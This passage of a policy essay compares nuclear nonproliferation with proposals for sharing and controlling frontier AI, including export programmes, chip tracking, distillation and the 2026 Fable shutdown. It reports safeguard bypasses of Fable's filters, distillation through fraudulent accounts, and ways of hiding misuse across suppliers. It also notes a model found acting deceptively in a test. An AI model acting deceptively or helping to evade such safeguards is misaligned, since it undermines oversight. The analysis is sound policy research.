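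Access might also reduce the number of countries that want their own frontier computing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government support useful AI applications abroad partly for this reason. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is based on similar reasoning and has had no clear success. The idea may work better for AI, since many governments mainly want good services and would rather not pay to build everything themselves. Access won't satisfy a government that wants its own computing because it fears being cut off.

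Access may be the wrong place to start for the poorest countries, because people need computers, electricity and a reliable internet connection before they can use a hosted model. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure and for applications aimed at development goals, which could begin immediately and carries little risk. Robert Cutler's objection to promising cheap atomic power applies equally to promising free access to a model that most people in a country can't use.

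### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, borrows Eisenhower's title for a proposed agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, combines three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would make frontier AI on its territory meet common standards aimed at preventing catastrophes, such as AI help with biological weapons.
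- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from frontier AI would help others to benefit, especially poorer members.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would work together to keep high-risk systems out of the hands of countries that had not joined.

Each commitment is supposed to make the others easier to accept. Regulation burdens a country, and the shared benefits compensate it. Regulation is also pointless if a developer can move to a country without rules, so members would use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The same controls would penalize a member that broke the rules, because it could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thinks the allies could carry out this threat because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

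This is closer in substance to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to Eisenhower's speech, which offered uranium without requiring promises in return. It also improves on the treaty by requiring the United States to regulate its own developers, whereas the nuclear powers never had to accept inspections like those they wanted for everyone else. Homi Bhabha's complaint about unequal rules would therefore apply less, at least on paper.

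O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could destabilise the agreement. A recipient might leave, keep the computing power and weights it had received, and use them to build the systems the agreement was meant to control. So the benefits have to be generous enough to attract members without making those that leave much better able to build such systems. The CIRUS reactor did not meet this requirement, because India could keep making plutonium there after it stopped needing Canadian fuel.

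Most of the benefits O'Keefe lists would pass, including subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, training and cash. The supplier can stop the first three at any time. It can't take back training, but an AI engineer without many chips is less of a threat than one with a large data centre. But governments keen on independence will ask for chips and weights, and he wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what the benefits should be.

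He acknowledges other weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does, so withholding them would do more damage to ordinary businesses and researchers. Nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. China is building its own chip industry and may offer aid with fewer conditions, which would make it an alternative supplier, as France was when it agreed to fuel Tarapur. And the plan works best if private companies do most of the frontier development, because a government may be lenient with a national champion and even more lenient with its own project.

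### An agency with two jobs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments first regulate training runs above a set amount of computation. The usual threshold when Belfield wrote was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. An International AI Agency would then check that national rules met a common standard. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate, promoting AI research and access while monitoring safeguards.

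A separate Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency by letting countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Belfield proposes starting with a unique number for each chip and a central register, then adding random checks that chips are where their owners say they are.

The IAEA's aid gave it little leverage over inspection, because a country that wanted a reactor could get one directly from the United States. Belfield ties compliance to something governments badly want and can get from very few sellers. In this respect AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology did, because by his count many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

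The agency still wouldn't own any chips. It would depend on governments to turn away customers who lacked a certificate, including important allies and buyers with billions to spend. Euratom's members were such customers in 1978, and the United States did not hold out against them for long. The agency would also have little to offer countries that want to use AI but don't plan to buy advanced chips.

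The plan assumes that frontier AI needs enormous, visible data centres. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such data centres unnecessary.

### A national project already in the lead

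If the United States gathered its frontier work into one national project that was well ahead of everyone else, it could offer a lot without giving up control. It could provide hosted access, reserved capacity, finished applications and a share of the profits while keeping the weights and the training decisions. It could also open secured data centres in friendly countries, at somewhat greater risk. But it couldn't expect to keep its lead if it gave out copies of its best weights or enough chips to train a rival.

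Other governments would want reasons to believe the offer would last. A country that gave up its own frontier training in return for access would have few ways to retaliate if the leading country later raised the price or cut the service. The leading country's written promise might be sincere, but a new president could think differently. Local data centres and shares in the profits would give the recipient some security, but no say if the project decided to build something dangerous.

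Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an arrangement that would. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research group, presents the note as unfinished work. The proposed arrangement is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

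The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip-making. They would pay for the project in proportion to their shares and ban any other frontier training on their territory. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only governments would vote.

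With 52%, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The note's examples of major decisions are what values and goals to train into the models, whether to release weights, and whether to deploy a system. Any four founders could therefore block a release, even if they held only a few per cent of the shares between them. The examples don't include starting a training run, which could matter a great deal if the danger arises before anyone deploys the model.

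Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full set. This design is much closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 than to Atoms for Peace. However, if one leader could use a kill switch alone, a single government could stop the project.

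Countries outside the project would get a more familiar bargain. If they agreed not to train frontier models, they would receive cheap but restricted hosted access, trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% shareholding. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project paid out a hypothetical $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, one with 50 million people would receive about $560 million, or $11 a person. That would help a poor country, but it would hardly compensate the country if AI replaced much of its workforce.

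A government that was already far ahead would seem to have little reason to agree to any of this. Forethought suggests that partners could persuade it by sharing the cost, providing talented staff and securing the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. Forethought accepts that many of these threats are far-fetched today and expects governments to make them only if they believe that overwhelmingly powerful AI is close. It also recommends that the smaller democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. This seems sensible, but they would need to do it soon, because Dutch and Japanese equipment will give them much less leverage once the leading project has all the chips it needs.

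### What the United States has offered since 2025

At the start of 2025, American policy focused mainly on control. In its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set worldwide rules on sales of the most powerful chips and on where companies could store advanced model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it.

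On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). The order's aims included worldwide adoption of American technologies and standards and "our continued technological dominance" (quoted in CyberScoop). Dulles had similar worries about Soviet reactors.

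The International Trade Administration published the detailed terms in April 2026 in its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies could apply to offer a package covering five layers: hardware and cloud services, data, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. Normally, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the owner of a model should be at least 51% American. No company from a "country of concern", a legal category aimed at rivals such as China, could take part.

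Nearly all these conditions apply to the sellers. The buyer's government can be offered a package without promising peaceful use, accepting inspection or regulating its own developers. Export licences for the chips can still impose such conditions, but the programme itself doesn't. Training local workers, which was central to Atoms for Peace, is optional.

The programme also allows a package to include an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, so the supplier need not keep the model to itself. The open-weight model can be foreign if it doesn't come from a country of concern and an American-owned company installs and supports it. In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide the models or most of the hardware for a package sold in its home country. A government that wants some ownership can therefore get it, if Washington agrees that this serves the American national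 interest.

Successful applicants are listed on a menu that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. They may also get faster review of export licences and referrals to government lenders, though the terms guarantee neither a licence nor a loan. In the 1950s the government went further and helped pay for many of the reactors.

The scheme drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), and some officials worried they had too few staff for the work. Under the published timetable, complete applications should have had an answer by about mid-September, but the department did not name the first 33 groups until 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the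 American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one package, in which the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud service. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with single deals, without offering all five layers.

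These results are applications and designations, and it is too early to expect many sales. A bigger doubt is whether the programme will change anything. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If companies would make the deals without it, the programme gives Washington little to bargain with.

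The government has more to bargain with when it licenses chips. On 23 November it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention the export programme. Up to 100,000 of the chips may go to Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and the department will monitor compliance. This is closer to the bilateral agreements of the 1950s, though the announcement mentions no limit on what the Qatari company may train.

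A rule published four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also depends on who runs the data centre. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there if they file reports.

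An American operator can refuse a suspicious customer and report to Washington, whereas no one had that kind of control over the heavy water in CIRUS. But the operator's chips are on foreign soil, like the leased uranium in the Danish reactor, and it could not stop a government that decided to take them. If Qatar took the chips, Washington could hold back later shipments, because Qatar's licences run through 2028, but it could do nothing about the chips already there.

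## Whether use of shared AI could be limited and checked

A bargain that gave governments American AI in return for a promise to use it safely would be wider than the Qatar deal, and would need more than rules about access to data centres. Supplier and recipient would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. The supplier would also need a way to detect broken promises, and a way to stop the abilities it shared from reaching countries that had made no such promise.

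### Where to draw the line

The 20% limit on enrichment was partly a convention, and the United States soon relaxed it. But any competent laboratory could measure enrichment and get the same answer, and fuel enriched to 19% stayed at that level unless someone put it through an enrichment plant.

Sophia Hatz and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, who have studied Atoms for Peace as a model for governing AI, argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Governments can hardly trade benefits for restrictions if they can't say which systems to restrict, and it is very difficult at present to verify that an advanced model is safe. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Civil and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology, though less so than Klyman and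 Piliero suggest. They say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose, but research reactors in several countries ran on uranium enriched to 90%, and Japan built its reprocessing plants for a civil programme. A government could still ban one nuclear material and allow another, whereas a general-purpose model's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same file.

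Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest restricting dangerous abilities instead of hardware, and examine "if-then commitments" as one way to do this. The parties agree in advance on tests, and on which results would trigger which restrictions. Development continues unless a model produces one of those results. A trigger might be that a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think such commitments could make safety promises more credible and might give more countries a part in setting the standards.

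Developers already do something like this without a treaty. In September 2024, a Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments judged that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several other leading developers have recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Test results can therefore work as a threshold in practice, but a less certain one than uranium enrichment. A laboratory can confirm that a fuel sample is enriched to less than 20%, whereas those other developers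 restricted their models as a precaution because they could not confirm that the models were below the danger point.

A company can act on that kind of doubt about its own model, but two governments would need tests whose results both accepted, and good tests are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A model's score also isn't fixed in the way that fuel's enrichment is. Better tools, better instructions or a little more training can raise it after the test.

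The amount of computation used in training is a closer match for enrichment, because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they concede that a fixed amount of computation yields a more capable model every year.

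Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, show how quickly such a limit goes out of date. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took just over a quarter as many and scored 22 points higher on Epoch's index of general ability. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on that index. Grok 4 scored almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 but may have taken more than 100 times as much computation to train, though the Grok estimate is speculative. A limit on uranium enrichment doesn't go out of date in this way, because a kilogram of 20% uranium contains as much uranium-235 now as it did in 1955.

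A supplier that hosts an AI model can control its use more precisely by deciding case by case which requests to answer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends controlling who can run queries, which queries they can run and at what scale. A hosted model could discuss drug design with anyone, discuss toxins only with approved laboratories, and refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent. A nuclear fuel supplier could not decide case by case how its fuel was used once the fuel had arrived.

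Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. Such a limit therefore works only if every supplier of comparable models enforces it.

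### What a supplier can observe

How much a supplier can check depends mainly on what it has handed over.

| What the recipient has | What the supplier can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Accounts, payments, requests, answers and refusals | The purpose of harmless-looking requests; work done with other companies' models |
| Exported chips | Location and, with inspectors or special hardware, the amount and type of computing | Smuggled chips; what a new model is for |
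| Copied weights | Almost nothing | Nearly all use, and every further copy |

The host of a model can log every request and look for patterns that no single request would show. One request for a model to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but if variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, someone is probably collecting the answers to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used such patterns and request metadata to trace some accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

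A host can still misread what it sees. Anthropic's September report describes a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as a real person in about three in four profiles. The operators sent roughly 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Their instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the other person was being deceived or charged for it. The operators used other companies' models for other jobs, such as making the profile pictures. Anthropic uncovered the scheme, but a government with more patience and better cover could presumably hide a weapons project similarly, by splitting it into innocuous questions for several suppliers.

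The same logs give other governments a reason to hesitate, because any ministry that uses a hosted model exposes its requests to the supplier. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's report describes what those requests contained. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another request contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

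*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds this conflict between openness and secrecy in several arms agreements. The United States rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing its companies' secrets. West Germany and Japan had similar fears about nuclear inspectors, but those inspectors worked for an international agency and could go only to agreed points. Under hosted access, by contrast, the supplier monitors use. An agreement could limit which logs the supplier keeps, but that would make misuse easier to hide.

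### Counting chips

Chips suit nuclear-style accounting better than any other part of AI. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Counting them could provide some of the assurance Belfield wants that nobody is secretly training a frontier model. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies find existing chips through supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and that new chips be tracked as they are made. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site.

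That limit is quite strict. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its rated speed, 16 chips would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The 100,000 chips that Qatar's national AI company may import could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, even if they were no faster than H100s, provided they worked together perfectly.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would first have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need regular physical access to do this until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. CNAS (2024) notes that simpler mechanisms of this kind are already common. iPhones use one to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses another to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips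 in its data centres. Recognising a forbidden training run is harder, and an owner with physical possession of the chips has time to look for ways round the monitoring.

Smuggling is a more immediate problem. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* cites extensive smuggling as evidence that buyers easily evade American controls. It proposes lighter restrictions for chips with better protection against smuggling and misuse, which would give manufacturers a reason to add that protection.

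The location of the chips also raises Homi Bhabha's old complaint about who gets inspected. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agency that treated all chips alike would do most of its work in the United States. If the United States exempted its own data centres, the agency would check little more than a quarter of the total.

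### Why nobody can do a stocktake of weights

Nuclear accounting works because if someone takes a kilogram of uranium out of a plant, the closing stock is a kilogram short. Copying an AI model leaves the original intact, so the same kind of check would not reveal the copy.

If a register lists one copy of a model at a data centre and an employee copies it overnight, an inspector the next morning may still find one copy, matching the register. The inspector can use a digital fingerprint to prove that the file is the right one, but not to rule out other copies. The employee could carry the new copy out on a portable drive, since a model made up of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte.

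The supplier can try to catch the copying as it happens, for example by capping how much data can leave the building. The IAEA similarly watches the exits of a plutonium plant, but it can also detect a loss later by checking the material balance. If an AI supplier misses the copying, no later count will reveal it.

Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since a laboratory can grow a new stock of a germ from one small sample. The treaty banning them has no inspectorate, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly ran a programme that violated it until defectors exposed the work. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably need strong verification. For copied weights, verification would mean relying on intelligence and informers, or on finding the chips that run the model.

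Removing a copied model's safeguards is also easy and cheap, according to Klyman and Piliero. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful model. The closest thing in Atoms for Peace was the publication of reprocessing chemistry. India still needed a plant to use that chemistry, while anyone with enough chips can run a model's weights the day they are published.

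In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, could turn security fixes into attacks. Its researchers gave the model a set of Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same without any supplier finding out.

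### Distillation

Hosted access protects the weights, but a competitor can still copy some of the model's abilities by using its answers. In distillation, a developer gives a strong "teacher" model many tasks, collects its answers, and trains its own "student" model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission.

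In distillation, a student model is trained on another model's answers and picks up its skills without its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over.

OpenAI began complaining publicly about unauthorised distillation in early 2025. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Later that month Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, and of using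 banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

Anthropic's September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, ranging from about 400,000 exchanges by Xiaomi over 20 days to more than 151 million by Alibaba between May and July. Alibaba's total was over nine times that of all three companies in the February report combined. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

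That last claim is hard to assess. The published counts measure how many answers the companies collected, not how much better their models became. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to stress the problem. The advisory also has at least one muddled date. It lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of that year. But the companies went to great trouble to collect so many answers, which suggests that they found them valuable.

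Distillation also weakens any limit on training computation. The student's developer reports only the computation it used itself, although the student also benefits from the computation used to train the teacher. The advisory similarly calls DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for one model misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

The apparent locations of the fraudulent customers are probably the most worrying detail for a country thinking of sharing its models abroad. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Moonshot got access through a reseller network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Serving more countries gives distillers more places to hide. However, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts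 against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. Limiting access to fewer, better-vetted customers seems to be a stronger defence than policing millions, but it also makes the offer much less generous.

### Distillation and nuclear training

Nuclear training is the closest parallel in Atoms for Peace, because a supplier can't recall distilled skills either.

The differences partly favour the AI supplier. Washington offered the training on purpose, whereas a model's host can try to detect and block distillation as it happens. Distilled skills also lose some of their value as newer models overtake them, while the reprocessing chemistry that India used is still good enough to make a bomb.

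In other ways distillation is worse. Training a nuclear workforce took years, and the scientists still needed a reactor and a chemical plant. They could also leave or refuse to work on weapons, which Hymans thinks helped to ruin Yugoslavia's programme. A distilled model needs only chips, and its owner can run thousands of copies. If the owner publishes the weights, everyone else gets the skills too.

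### How long a lead lasts

The gap between closed and open-weight models roughly indicates how long a supplier can control a given ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

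Other measurements are similar in size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in hacking ability is wider, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

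These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. If the same bias affects Raschka's figure, the real gap is closer to six months. That is still much shorter than the roughly two decades that the United States dominated the sale of enriched uranium. A government that dislikes the terms for a hosted model can wait about six months and download a comparable model, although it would then need its own chips to run it.

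### Whether nonproliferation is the wrong frame

Some critics think the whole comparison with nuclear technology misleads governments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls are essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but people smuggle them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article also stresses, much as O'Keefe does, that AI has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology. It favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

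CNAS (2024) had taken the opposite view the previous September. It pointed out that 32 countries run nuclear power plants and only nine have nuclear weapons, and argued that governments could get a similar result for AI by controlling access to chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argued that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The material balance is a good example of such a policy.

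The critics' argument about excludable inputs seems right, and it counts against plans that rely on keeping chips from outsiders, as Chips for Peace partly does. It has less force against hosted access, because a host can set conditions on the use of its own model without controlling every route to AI. It can refuse a single request, tighten its rules overnight or close an account, and it keeps learning how its customers behave. Canada could do none of this with the CIRUS reactor. A supplier of hosted AI therefore has more continuing control than a seller of reactors had, though only over the model it hosts.

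AI Frontiers also observes that even a crude old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This makes leaks less serious for economic or military competition, because a country with last year's model is still behind. Leaks remain serious where an ability is dangerous in itself. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon remains good enough after better models appear, and a free copy works as well as a hosted one. A lead of six or seven months is more useful for software flaws, because companies can use the hosted model to find and repair their own flaws before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models.

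## What happened when access to American AI models was withdrawn

Anthropic began using its lead for this kind of repair work in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the general public, so that they could look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June it extended the scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to take part.

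Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The public version came back on 1 July, but ENISA did not get to test the more powerful one until September.

### The order of 12 June

The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

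Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that fast, so it cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

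The government cited national security. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said another company claimed to have got round the model's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused. Nolan cites one account that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

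Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law with clear and fair procedures. It also argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the American order did not affect.

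Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass. But officials had to decide within about a day, and the main person reassuring them was the head of the company selling the model.

### Trusted partners

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* quotes a diplomatic source as saying that the partners could be countries or companies. The summit ended without an agreement on the plan.

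On 26 June Lutnick used the same phrase in a letter to Anthropic, quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter dropped the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" of Mythos 5 and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreigners could therefore use the model if they worked for an approved American organisation, but allied governments still could not. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

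The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved American organisations for now.

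The end of the order therefore did little at first for foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5. ENISA began testing it only in September, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on the 10th. ENISA may have lost only a promise of access. Some accounts say the EU had access to Mythos 5 from 2 June and then lost it, but the model was not public until a week later, and new partners had to pass security checks before they could use any version. By the time Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos 5, the company had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

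### Britain's testers

Britain had been in a better position than the EU. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and it had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get early access, and Anthropic gave no public explanation for withholding the model from the institute.

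On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says that a British official confirmed the report. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

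If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, and the American tests run until the day of release, the British can't test the model beforehand, when a developer can most easily fix what they find. The United States would also lose the benefit of British testing before release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. In July, the British institute had found Mythos 5 behaving deceptively, without being prompted to, during a cybersecurity test.

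The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers may again give the institute early access, but they don't have to, and this administration or the next could reverse course again.

### The power to switch a model off

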